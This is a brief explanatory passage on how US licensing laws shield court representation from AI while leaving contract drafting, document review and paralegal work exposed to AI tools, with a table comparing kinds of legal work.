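Licensing laws protect some legal work from AI much better than other work.

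| Work | Can the client use AI without a lawyer? |
|---|---|
| Speaking for someone else in court | No |
| An individual's own lawsuit | Yes |
| A company's lawsuit | Generally no, because US companies must appear through a lawyer |
| An individual's own will or lease | Yes |
| A company's own contracts | Yes |

A manufacturer that is sued over faulty parts therefore needs a lawyer, but it can negotiate its supply contracts without one. If it wants a lawyer to approve them, an in-house lawyer with an AI tool can do so, and no licensing law requires it to pay an outside firm to draft them. Much of the work large companies send to law firms is contracts like these, so licensing does little to protect those firms' billable hours.

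Even when work is reserved for license holders, the law only requires one of them to be responsible for the result, so a partner can use software for research and first drafts. Document review has even less protection, since the appeals court in Lola's overtime case accepted that sorting documents under someone else's instructions might not count as practicing law.

Paralegals are the most exposed, because the rule that lets them work under a lawyer's supervision also lets the lawyer use software instead.
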